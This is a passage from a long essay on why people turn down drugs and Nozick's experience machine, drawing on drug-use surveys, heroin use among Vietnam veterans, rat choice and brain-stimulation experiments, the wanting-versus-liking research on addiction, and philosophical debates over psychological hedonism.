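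Jerald Bachman, Lloyd Johnston and Patrick O'Malley (1990) tested whether cocaine use had fallen among high school seniors because students had become more conventional. Adjusting for factors such as religious commitment, truancy and evenings out barely changed the downward trend, but adjusting for perceived risk and disapproval accounted for it. They had found the same pattern for marijuana two years earlier.

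The causation could still partly run the other way, because people who stop using a drug may start to think worse of it. Katherine Keyes and colleagues (2011) partly avoided this problem by comparing the attitudes of whole birth cohorts, using data on nearly a million students. Students in cohorts where fewer than half disapproved of marijuana had about 3.5 times the odds of using it, compared with students in the most disapproving cohorts. This held even after the researchers adjusted for each student's own disapproval. A teenager who has nothing against marijuana is apparently still less likely to smoke it if most others their age disapprove.

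Marijuana later fit the theory poorly. The share of seniors who saw great risk in using it regularly fell from 58% in 2005 to under 30% in 2018, yet the share who had used it in the past year stayed at about 35%. By 2025, past-year use had fallen to about 26%, according to *Monitoring the Future National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Patrick and colleagues, 2026). Perceived risk clearly isn't the only thing that affects use, and it may matter less for a drug that few students ever thought would kill them.

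Perceived risk is a belief about harm, so the cocaine story is mostly about avoiding harm. Disapproval is harder to interpret. A student might disapprove of cocaine because it kills people, or because she thinks it's pathetic to get happiness from a powder. The second attitude is closer to Nozick's, but a question about disapproval doesn't distinguish the two. Between 1986 and 1987, students learned that cocaine could kill a healthy young athlete. It seems unlikely that they also came to value contact with reality much more in that time.

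### Heroin in Vietnam

In 1971, the US government feared that thousands of soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted to heroin. It asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. She and her colleagues studied about 900 enlisted men who had returned that September. Roughly half came from a random sample and half from a list of men whose urine had tested positive for drugs when they left Vietnam. The team interviewed the men 8 to 12 months after their return and checked their answers with new urine tests.

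Heroin in Vietnam was cheap, and pure enough to smoke. About 85% of the American soldiers said they had been offered it there. About 35% tried it, and roughly one in five of all the soldiers became addicted to narcotics. After returning to the United States, only 5% of those who had been addicted relapsed into addiction within ten months, and 12% within three years. Most of the men who had been addicted had no treatment. About half of them used heroin at least once after coming home, but most of those who did were not addicted again.

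Robins's study comes closer than the national surveys to measuring refusal, because so many of the men were offered heroin. Assuming everyone who tried it had been offered it, about six in ten of the men who were offered heroin never took it. They were young men far from home in a war, and heroin was cheap there.

The sharp drop after the men returned has several possible causes. Heroin in the United States was more expensive and less pure, and using it usually meant injecting it and risking arrest. The men also had families, girlfriends and jobs again. Robins can't separate the effect of these deterrents from that of the better alternatives, since both changed when the men came home. The Army had also started testing men before departure and keeping back anyone who failed. About a tenth failed, fewer than had been addicted, so many men evidently managed to stop in order to go home.

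A preference for reality explains little of the drop, because the men presumably valued reality about as much in Vietnam as at home. Reality in Vietnam may have been horrible enough to outweigh a constant preference for it, much as Rowland interprets the choice of the machine over prison, but then the drop would be explained mostly by the men's lives getting better. Nearly all the evidence about causes has the same limit, because researchers compare years, places or people to learn why drug use varies. A preference that nearly everyone has all the time would not show up in such comparisons, even if it kept drug use lower everywhere.

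### Rats with something better to do

Rats and mice quickly learn to like cocaine. In an experiment Smith and Grisel describe, mice came to prefer a place after receiving a single dose there. For decades, researchers let rats press levers for drugs, and the rats pressed a lot. But their cages were otherwise empty, so these experiments couldn't show whether the rats would choose cocaine over something else.

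Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues (2007) let rats press only one of two levers on each trial. One delivered a dose of cocaine straight into the bloodstream, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Neither higher doses of cocaine nor a history of steadily increasing cocaine use reversed the preference. In a 2010 study by the same laboratory, fewer than 15% of the rats with the heaviest past cocaine use kept choosing cocaine when they could have a sweet drink instead.

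Saccharin tastes like sugar but has no calories, so a preference for real nourishment can't explain why a rat would choose it over cocaine. The rats presumably have no concept of reality, so an animal can refuse a powerful drug without valuing reality.

Company can draw rats away from drugs as well as sugar can. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a dose of methamphetamine or heroin and a minute with another rat. The rats, including those with the most addiction-like behavior, overwhelmingly chose the other rat. They did so less often when the researchers shocked them for choosing company or made them wait for the door to the other rat to open. The effect of delay may matter for people, because the good things that compete with heroin, such as a career or a marriage, tend to arrive slowly.

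The results depend on the setup. Rats taste saccharin at once, while cocaine takes several seconds to reach their brains. Youna Vandaele and colleagues (2016) found that rats shifted toward cocaine when they had to choose while still under its influence, perhaps because cocaine suppresses appetite. After long daily access to a drug, rats are also more likely to prefer it to saccharin if the drug is heroin rather than cocaine.

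People often cite an older experiment, Rat Park, to support the broader claim that addiction is really a response to a bad environment. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues housed some rats alone in standard cages and others together in an enclosure about 200 times as large, with toys and room to mate and raise young. Both groups could drink plain water or a sweetened morphine solution. In one phase, the caged rats drank 19 times as much morphine as the rats in the enclosure.

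Replications have been mixed. Bruce Petrie (1996) repeated the experiment, tried to improve the measurements, and found no such difference between the groups. He suggested that the strains of rats might differ genetically. Suzanne Gage and Harry Sumnall (2019) reviewed the original work and pointed to small samples and problems in measuring how much each rat drank. In later studies, rats in more interesting cages often, but not always, took less of a drug. The choice experiments are better evidence because the alternative is available at the moment of choice and the researchers can change it while keeping the drug the same.

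There is some evidence from people too. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counseling, but half could also earn vouchers for goods with each clean urine test. The voucher group averaged 11.7 weeks in a row without cocaine, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. The vouchers gave patients a small, immediate reward for not taking cocaine, presumably without making them care more about reality.

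### What about rich food?

People who would never touch heroin still eat ice cream when they aren't hungry, and many drink alcohol. According to SAMHSA, 44.4% of Americans aged 12 or older drank in the past month. Stobbe reports in *Teen drug use remains low* that two-thirds of American 12th graders in 2025 had gone a month without alcohol, marijuana, cigarettes or e-cigarettes. But Miech and colleagues found that 43% of 12th graders use energy drinks, and about 23% have at least one a day. Over the same year, 1.4% used cocaine and 0.9% used heroin.

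All this suggests that people object to the consequences of taking a shortcut to pleasure, not to the shortcut itself. When a pleasure is cheap, legal and unlikely to do serious harm soon, people mostly take it. Nicotine may be another example. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Americans who smoked in the past month fell from 14.6% to 12.4%, while the share who vaped nicotine rose from 8.3% to 10.1%. Some of this shift probably came from people who wanted nicotine without the tar.

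The popularity of ice cream is only weak evidence against Nozick. People may eat more of it than their bodies need, but the ice cream is real and they have no false beliefs about it. They can value reality for its own sake and still want dessert. The popularity of rich food does count against the idea that people dislike *all* pleasures that bypass their natural purpose, as does the fact that hardly anyone objects to diet soda because its sweetness is fake.

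People also don't simply avoid whatever does the most harm. Smith and Grisel put the worldwide death toll from alcohol at about 2.6 million a year, compared with roughly 600,000 for all other drugs except tobacco. Far more people drink than take other drugs, so this doesn't mean that a glass of wine is more dangerous than a dose of heroin. But alcohol does serious harm, and billions of people accept it because it is familiar and their friends drink it. People respond to the harms they notice, and custom strongly influences which ones those are.

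### A harmless drug

Suppose a drug were not addictive, had no side effects, and left the user's mind clear. Some people say they would still refuse it, because the pleasure would not be *about* anything. Imagine a woman who drops out of a marathon at mile nine and then takes a pill that makes her feel as proud as if she had finished. She knows she didn't finish, and the pill doesn't harm her, but many people would find her pride a bit hollow.

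The best reply to the argument from rich food is that the pleasure of ice cream doesn't need to be about anything, whereas pride and joy are usually responses to something that has happened. This difference would explain why the same person happily eats dessert but turns down the pill. It might also explain some refusals of Hindriks and Douven's pill.

Researchers have asked people about mood pills more directly. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people which traits they would be willing to improve with a drug. They were much less willing to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than traits such as memory. Laura Cabrera, Nicholas Fitz and Peter Reiner (2015) had Americans and Canadians read about someone who takes a pill to improve one of 12 cognitive, emotional or social capacities. People were more comfortable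 with the pill when it brought the person up to normal than when it took them beyond normal.

Neither result quite supports the idea that pleasure must be about something. The reluctance in the first study fits Nozick's second reason for refusing the machine, that people want to *be* a certain sort of person, but it also fits a simple fear of turning into someone else. In the second study, people may have thought that someone below normal needs the pill more. A preference for feelings that suit the facts would predict, more specifically, that people would accept a pill to lift a depression that has no cause but refuse one that removes their grief at a funeral.

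The reluctance in the first study was also easy to change. When Riis and colleagues wrote advertisements that presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really are, instead of as enhancing them, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose, and people no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental traits. A firm objection to pleasure from a pill should not depend so much on how the pill is advertised. Some people may well have such an objection, but many others seem to care whether they can see the drug as helping them live their own life.

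## Is being drawn to a drug or an electrode the same as enjoying it?

Real drugs may differ from the imaginary harmless pill in more than their side effects. If Robinson and Berridge are right that drugs can increase wanting without increasing liking, someone who turns down heroin may be refusing a compulsion more than a pleasure. The description of the experience machine includes pleasure but not compulsion, so refusing heroin and refusing the machine would have less in common than they seem to.

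### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The original wirehead experiment began with a misplaced electrode. Thompson's *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds went to his laboratory at McGill University one Sunday to test equipment. He planned to study a brain region involved in arousal and wanted to know whether stimulating it was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. He used a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current, and the rat kept returning to where it had received the last one.

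Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats control the current. They put electrodes in different parts of the brains of 15 rats and gave each rat a lever. Each test day, pressing the lever turned on the current during the first three hours and did nothing during the next 30 minutes. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once.

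SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954)*, report that four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, responded in 75–92% of intervals when the lever delivered current and in 6–21% when it didn't. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere did the opposite, never responding while the current was available, presumably because they found it unpleasant.

In later experiments, described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats pressed a lever about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, about 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times at one site in the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate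 for food. In another test, a hungry rat stopped where it received stimulation in a maze and never went on to the food.

Olds also had the rats run a maze for the current, and the time they took on their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds to 12 seconds by the fourth day. They had received no current since the day before, so it could not have been forcing them to move on those first runs, and they must have remembered where to get it.

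The current was clearly a reward in the sense that it changed what the rats did later, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed it. Olds and Milner measured the current's effect on behavior, and they described it as "control exercised over the animal's behavior" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

Also, not all the rats behaved as if they could never get enough. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day to do so. But rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted.

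### People with electrodes

People can say how electrical brain stimulation feels, but few have had the chance, and some of them should never have been in the experiments. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans. The best-known patient, "B-19", was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and repeated hospital admissions for suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) reported that stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria and sexual motivation, which they used to try to make him heterosexual.

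According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, B-19 once pressed his septal button 1,200 times in three hours, about once every nine seconds. He reported feeling pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever Heath took the device away.

B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he could freely refuse. That is also a reason to be careful with what he said, since he depended on the man questioning him, who hoped for a particular answer and decided when he could use the button. He was also so depressed that a break from misery might have felt like pleasure.

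Results from Heath's earlier patients were more mixed. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 report on two of them, concluded that patients will stimulate some brain regions very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an excerpt from the physiologist José Delgado, describes what seems to be one of the two, a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favorite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a good reason to press it regardless of how it felt.

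The clearest case of compulsion involved a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reported that the current also gave her erotic sensations. According to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, even though the highest setting had disturbed her heart rhythm. She did not reach orgasm. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then demanded it back.

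All these patients reported something pleasant, so the cases don't show that people will press a button that gives no pleasure. But the man with narcolepsy and the woman with chronic pain don't sound blissful. The woman asked her family to keep the device from her, which a blissful person wouldn't normally do. For both patients, pressing the button seems closer to scratching an itch, where each scratch feels good and makes the next one harder to resist.

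### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain such cases by distinguishing liking from wanting, which usually occur together. Liking is the enjoyment of a reward when it comes. Wanting, in their technical sense, is a pull toward a reward or toward a cue that predicts it, such as the smell of coffee. They call this pull incentive salience.

Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward, how much of the reward it takes, and how eagerly it approaches the associated cues. They measure liking by filming faces. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Human adults can also rate their enjoyment. A rat's face is only indirect evidence of how the rat feels, but it is better evidence than lever presses, because a rat can lick its lips without having worked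 for the food.

Blocking dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, did not make sweet tastes less pleasant, although Berridge had expected it to. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, yet they still licked their lips normally when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a taste they had liked. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are also short of dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

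Extra dopamine increases wanting but, again, has little effect on liking. In experiments that Luke Muehlhauser cites in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), mice with raised dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food but showed no more enjoyment when they got it. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients crave L-Dopa, another Parkinson's drug, and visit several neurologists to get more, but they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

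Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, say that large and robust brain systems produce wanting, while smaller and more fragile ones produce liking. The wanting system includes the mesolimbic dopamine pathway, which runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. The liking system includes a small "hotspot" inside the nucleus accumbens, where opioid-like chemicals can make sweetness more pleasant. This difference in size might help explain why getting a rat to press a lever seems easier than giving it pleasure.

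### How a drug can become more wanted

Incentive-sensitization theory applies this distinction to addiction. Repeated doses of a drug, especially in binges with breaks between them, make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. The person wants the drug more, but their liking for it can stay the same or fall. In a ten-year study cited by Robinson and Berridge, drinkers who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

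The pull comes in bursts, mostly in places where the person expects to find the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically crave a cigarette toward the end of a long flight, but not in the middle. This makes addiction hard to anticipate from the outside, because someone who feels no desire for a drug on Monday can be unable to think of anything else on Friday.

People can also work for a drug without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between two buttons, one delivering salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

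In the most extreme example, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas, which are involved in emotion and motivation, whenever the rats encountered a metal rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice and then stay away, but these rats kept touching it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. Nothing suggests that the shocks had become pleasant. Robinson and Berridge take this as proof that wanting can occur with no liking at all, though they think that happens in only a few extreme cases of human addiction.

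### A sudden taste for salt

In the electrode and drug experiments, the animals had usually received a reward before they came to want it. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether wanting needs such a history. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.)

Researchers taught 12 rats that when one metal lever slid into the cage, a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. The rats hated the salt water and learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, which they liked, and a third predicted nothing.

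After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the lever.

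If a cue's pull were just a running average of past rewards, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted the salt again and found it good. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model in which the brain calculates the pull afresh each time:

pull of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV

Here r is the value learned from experience, and κ represents the present state of the body and brain. V is the predicted value of what comes afterward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and V is zero, κ has to exceed about 7.4 to make the lever attractive. Raising κ for every cue would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, but that didn't happen, so κ must depend on what the cue predicts. The rats needed to remember that this lever meant salt, not just something bad.

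Over 80% of the rats in this experiment licked their lips or made similar movements at the lever before any salt arrived, and they showed that they liked the salt when it came. They had never enjoyed it before, but the experiment is not an example of wanting without liking. The finding may not extend far beyond cues. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, drew on the lever experiment and later acknowledged that other rat experiments seem to contradict it.

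### Disagreements about dopamine

Robinson and Berridge believe there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting. But the theory is their own, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure. On that rival view, addicted people have too little dopamine activity and take drugs to make up for it. The evidence for the rival view includes brain scans showing fewer dopamine receptors in some addicted people, but heavy drug use could have caused the loss.

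Others dispute dopamine's role in heroin addiction in particular, arguing that rats will take opioids even without dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids trigger dopamine release indirectly, by quieting the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. Even if the critics are right, heroin addiction might still involve wanting without liking, but through a different mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine activity reflects how a reward compares with what the animal has learned to expect, or how attractive the reward is right now. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes recordings from dopamine neurons in rats tasting salt. The neurons' activity dropped below its usual level when the rats had enough salt, but when the rats lacked salt, it peaked higher than it had for sugar. This fits the idea that the body's needs affect dopamine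 activity. However, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) notes, a lack of salt strongly increases both wanting and liking, so the recordings can't show which one the activity reflected.

Wanting and liking can occur separately, whatever dopamine turns out to do. Some rats lick their lips at sugar but never go to get it, and others seek out a rod that causes them pain.

### Refusing to be hooked

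Suppose a man turns down heroin because he has watched his brother chase it for years without seeming to enjoy it. He doesn't believe heroin would bring him lasting bliss, so he isn't choosing reality over bliss, and his refusal can't support Nozick's explanation.

It doesn't give much support to the learned avoidance explanation for refusing the machine either. Someone who has learned that heroin takes over people's lives and then disappoints them has no reason from that to refuse a machine that provides the experiences it is supposed to, unless he worries that bliss itself is habit-forming. If the machine increased its users' wanting, they might sign up again after two years even if they hadn't enjoyed it.

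Drugs still resemble the machine in that many of them feel good, particularly at first. Someone who refuses a first line of cocaine at a party may well be giving up a pleasant evening. The resemblance is strongest for the first dose and weakest for people who are already addicted.

Muehlhauser uses the science of wanting to support Nozick. He argues that if the brain can want things without liking them, then people don't desire only pleasure, and it makes sense that they refuse a machine that offers only pleasure. One commenter on his essay replied that a better machine would stimulate wanting as well.

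A bigger problem is that "wanting" here means the pull of a cue, which people may not endorse. The woman with the electrode felt a strong pull toward her stimulator, but she asked her family to hide it. People who say in a survey that they would rather live in the real world are expressing a considered preference, which is much more like her request than the pull she felt. The experiments show that something other than pleasure can motivate a brain, but not whether anyone's considered preference for reality has such a motive.

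### A machine that changes desires

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, separates pleasure from reality in a different way, using an imagined device that changes only what people want. Minor brain surgery makes you desire everything that actually happens. You then return to your ordinary life with no false beliefs about it, enjoy it all, and are never frustrated. But because you approve of everything, you lose any motivation to act and sink into "a pitiable lethargy".

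The paper criticizes the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This theory can explain why the experience machine is bad for people who want to write a real novel, since they never write one inside it. But it also seems to imply that people should use the desire machine, which satisfies every desire by changing the desires to fit the world.

If people should judge a change in their desires by the desires they have beforehand, as defenders of the theory could say, then nearly every change would look like a mistake, even when a child stops wanting to be an astronaut. If they should judge it by the desires they will have afterward, easily satisfied desires look better than difficult ones and desires that events have already satisfied look best, so this standard would favor entering the machine.

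Another reply is that new desires should grow coherently out of old ones, which would rule out sudden surgery. The paper objects that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, and that Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Even if coherence gave people a reason not to enter, it wouldn't explain why life after the surgery is worse for them.

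The paper's own solution is that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is worth desiring. Someone who has come to desire every injustice in the world gains little from getting their wish. The drawback is that a person's desires alone no longer determine what is good for them.

People who refuse the desire machine can't be doing so to stay in contact with reality, because its users never lose that contact. If most people would refuse it, they must also care about something else, perhaps about being a certain sort of person, which was Nozick's second reason. But the paper relies on intuition and offers no survey, and the user's lethargy may explain much of the horror. A fairer test would describe someone who stays as active as before and is content however things turn out, a life some readers might envy.

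The desire machine is also nearly the opposite of addiction. Its user approves of everything and doesn't feel driven to do anything, whereas an addicted person can feel driven toward a drug they wish they had never tried. Someone could refuse both because they want to keep their current desires, without objecting to pleasure or caring whether it comes from anything real.

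## Can a preference learned through pleasure be a preference for its own sake?

Hedonists about motivation, who think people want only pleasure and the absence of pain, can explain why people refuse the machine without mentioning reality. The thought of spending the rest of your life in a tank is horrible, and refusing makes it go away. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson discuss this defence in *Unto Others* (1998), a book on the evolution of unselfish behavior. They believe hedonism is false, but they don't think the experience machine refutes it, because hedonists have this defence.

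### When the thought of plugging in hurts

*Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a lecture handout on Sober and Wilson's book, considers how a hedonist could explain refusing the machine. Suppose a woman decides at noon whether to enter it at one o'clock. The hedonist could point to the unpleasant hour in between, when she would say goodbye to everyone and wait for the electrodes. Sober and Wilson reject this explanation because one bad hour can't outweigh decades of bliss. The hedonist then points to the time before noon, while she is still deciding. On this account, imagining the machine upsets her more than imagining her ordinary life, and she chooses whichever is more pleasant to imagine.

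In the first version, she wants as much pleasure as possible over her lifetime, so she should accept if the pleasure she would get in the machine, minus the distress of getting in, is greater than the pleasure of her ordinary life. Nozick describes the machine so that it is. In the second version, she compares only how the thought of the machine and the thought of her ordinary life feel now. As long as the thought of the tank still upsets her, her answer stays the same however much pleasure the machine would give her.

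The handout calls this hedonism of the "present moment". Its objection is that people often put up with something unpleasant for later pleasure, as when they book a root canal. A hedonist can reply that the thought of a summer with toothache feels even worse. That may be true of root canals, but the defence has to assume it is true of every choice anyone makes.

It also has to assume that the thought of plugging in upsets people for some reason other than caring about reality. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that we usually get pleasure from things because we already want them, as when we enjoy a meal because we were hungry. The same seems true of pain. The thought of leaving your daughter behind hurts because you want to be with her.

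Sober and Wilson reply to Butler that the desire for the meal could come from a desire for pleasure. This reply works less well for the experience machine. If a woman wants contact with reality only because she believes it will bring her more pleasure, she should stop wanting it once she stops believing this, and the thought of losing it should no longer upset her. If it still does, the hedonist has to explain her distress some other way. It could be leftover dread, like the fear of flying in someone who knows that planes are safe. Sober and Wilson suggest that people may be morally repelled because plugging in resembles suicide.

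The best test is a case where refusing feels worse than accepting. In one of the handout's examples, a patient has a terminal disease. Either she never finds out and dies in her sleep some weeks later, or she learns the truth and spends her last weeks in fear. Suppose she suspects something and could ask her doctor, but the thought of asking terrifies her and the thought of dropping the subject is a relief. Present-moment hedonism predicts that she won't ask, but surely some patients in her position do.

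A hedonist can say that not knowing must have felt even worse to those patients, and for many it probably did. But if the only evidence that it felt worse is that they asked, no choice could count against the view. To test it, researchers would need to measure how each thought feels before the person chooses.

They could do the same with the machine. Imagine a widower who could have the experience of living with his wife again. When he considers refusing, he pictures going home to an empty house, and when he considers accepting, he feels better than he has in months. Nobody seems to have tested cases like this, but if people rate the thought of accepting as more pleasant and still refuse, present-moment hedonism is false.

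Sober and Wilson reject the experience machine argument against hedonism and offer an evolutionary argument in its place. In *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, Lemos (2004) thinks the evolutionary argument is too weak as it stands, and defends the machine argument against their objections and those in Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness*. The present-moment defence seems a poor way to save hedonism, because it gives up the idea that people are trying to have pleasant lives.

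### Two kinds of hedonism

Even if people want more than pleasure, pleasure might still determine which of their desires last. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates these two ideas, which he thinks philosophers have run together since Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure govern mankind. (In what follows, "pleasure" includes avoiding pain.)

- **Inferential hedonism:** whenever a person desires something other than pleasure, she does so only because she believes that satisfying the desire will promote her own pleasure. Usually she believes that one will cause the other, as with a warm meal. She may also believe that the thing is *part* of pleasure or happiness, as some people think of health.
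- **Reinforcement hedonism:** a person can have ultimate desires for anything at all, but each of them persists only because of its association with pleasure. She doesn't need to have any beliefs about this association.

Ultimate desires are terminal preferences. Inferential hedonism is a claim about what people ultimately want, whereas reinforcement hedonism is a claim about what keeps their wants alive. Garson compares a person's desires to a population under natural selection. Some are perhaps innate and others acquired, and those that bring no pleasure die out. (He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since desires don't reproduce.)

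An obvious objection is that some desires last a lifetime without ever being satisfied. Garson gives the example of a monk who always wants sex and never has it. Garson answers that people can get pleasure from imagining a desire satisfied, not only from satisfying it. The monk enjoys the thought of sex, and this acts as a "virtual reinforcement scheme" that keeps his desire going. Someone can likewise enjoy imagining revenge while expecting the real thing to be unpleasant. This is compatible with reinforcement hedonism but hard to reconcile with inferential hedonism.

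Suppose a woman wants to live in the real world. Her desire may have begun with ordinary pleasures, such as making a friend laugh and knowing the laugh was sincere, and it may persist partly because she likes to think of herself as someone who faces facts. If reinforcement hedonism is true, she can refuse the machine without calculating that reality will be more pleasant. She wants reality for its own sake, though she would eventually stop wanting it if it never brought her pleasure, even in imagination.

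Some philosophers would still care how she came to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz (2019) call a desire to help others "non-classical" altruism if the person learned it through reward, since she has it only because it benefited her. They still count it as altruism. By the same reasoning, a preference for reality learned through reward would still be a preference for reality.

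### Which parents would evolution favor?

Garson rejects inferential hedonism mainly because of Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument. Parents typically care for their children, and natural selection presumably made them that way. It could have done so by giving parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them an ultimate desire only for their own pleasure, and made looking after children pleasant. Sober and Wilson compare these designs in three respects:

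1. **Availability.** Both designs need only a mind with beliefs and desires, so the necessary mutations were about equally likely to occur.
2. **Energy.** The designs differ only in what the parent wants, and it shouldn't take more calories to want your child to eat than to want to eat yourself.
3. **Reliability.** A hedonistic parent has to believe that caring for the child will bring pleasure. If this belief fails, so does the care. A parent who simply wants the child to do well doesn't depend on that belief.

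The first design is more reliable and no worse in the other respects, so Sober and Wilson think it is more likely to have evolved.

Stephen Stich objects that the hedonistic parent's belief that child care will be pleasant might be so entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it, which would make that parent just as reliable. Garson replies that Stich's parent still has one more part that can go wrong, since a mutation could stop the belief from forming, and that even small differences in reliability matter over a long enough time. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a difference nobody has measured. Stich also points out that natural selection doesn't always find the best design, and Garson treats the argument as strong but not decisive evidence.

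The argument is hard to use against reinforcement hedonism. Sober and Wilson could assume that their two designs need the same energy because both use the same machinery with different desires. Reinforcement hedonism differs from its rivals in the machinery, so someone would first have to find out how much energy each mechanism needs.

### What would refute reinforcement hedonism?

Garson says his view would be threatened if pleasure and the strengthening of desires had a common cause and neither affected the other. Suppose a dopamine signal makes a bun taste good and separately makes you want another one. Pleasure and desire would then rise together, but the pleasure wouldn't strengthen the desire, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows. Garson thinks the evidence so far is inconclusive.

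The research on wanting and liking already provides some evidence against Garson's view. Pleasure can't explain why some of the drinkers in the ten-year study came to want alcohol more without liking it more. It might still explain why their desire persisted, since their liking stayed high. A desire that lasted for years after both the thing and the thought of it had stopped being pleasant would be clearer evidence against him.

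He also uses addiction to answer a different objection, that reinforcement hedonism is true by definition because he can call whatever strengthens a desire "pleasure". If a drug could strengthen a desire by acting on the wanting system alone, the view could be false, so it isn't true by definition. He concedes that he has no argument against other mechanisms that keep desires going, so the claim that only pleasure does this is the weakest part of his view. But if there are other mechanisms, a preference for reality could even more easily be a preference for its own sake.

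Laboratory evidence hasn't refuted inferential hedonism either. Garson points out that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it. Parkinson's patients who crave their medication without greatly enjoying it come close, but they may still expect a little pleasure.

### The miser and the sailor

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill explained the desire for virtue in a similar way to the miser's desire for money. He wrote that people originally desire virtue only because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. Through this association, they can come to feel that virtue is good in itself and desire it as strongly as anything else. He added that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because they find it pleasant to know they have it or painful to know they lack it.

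It isn't obvious which kind of hedonist this makes Mill. If the miser must believe that having money is part of being happy, Mill is an inferential hedonist. If it is enough that the miser enjoys counting his money, whatever he believes, Mill's view seems closer to Garson's.

The psychologist Gordon Allport went further in 1937, arguing that adult motives can grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. He called this "functional autonomy." One of his examples is a man who first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea.

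The sailor example shows that a desire can outlive its original purpose, but it doesn't refute reinforcement hedonism, because the sailor presumably enjoys thinking about the sea. Allport and Garson would disagree only about a sailor who still wants the sea when neither it nor the thought of it gives him any pleasure.

Mill also noticed that people can keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped desiring it. Allport later made a related distinction between habits and addictions that merely carry on and interests and values a person regards as part of who they are. A banker who visits the harbor every Sunday could be an example of either. To tell which, you would have to change something about the harbor and see whether he still goes.

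### Telling a goal from a habit

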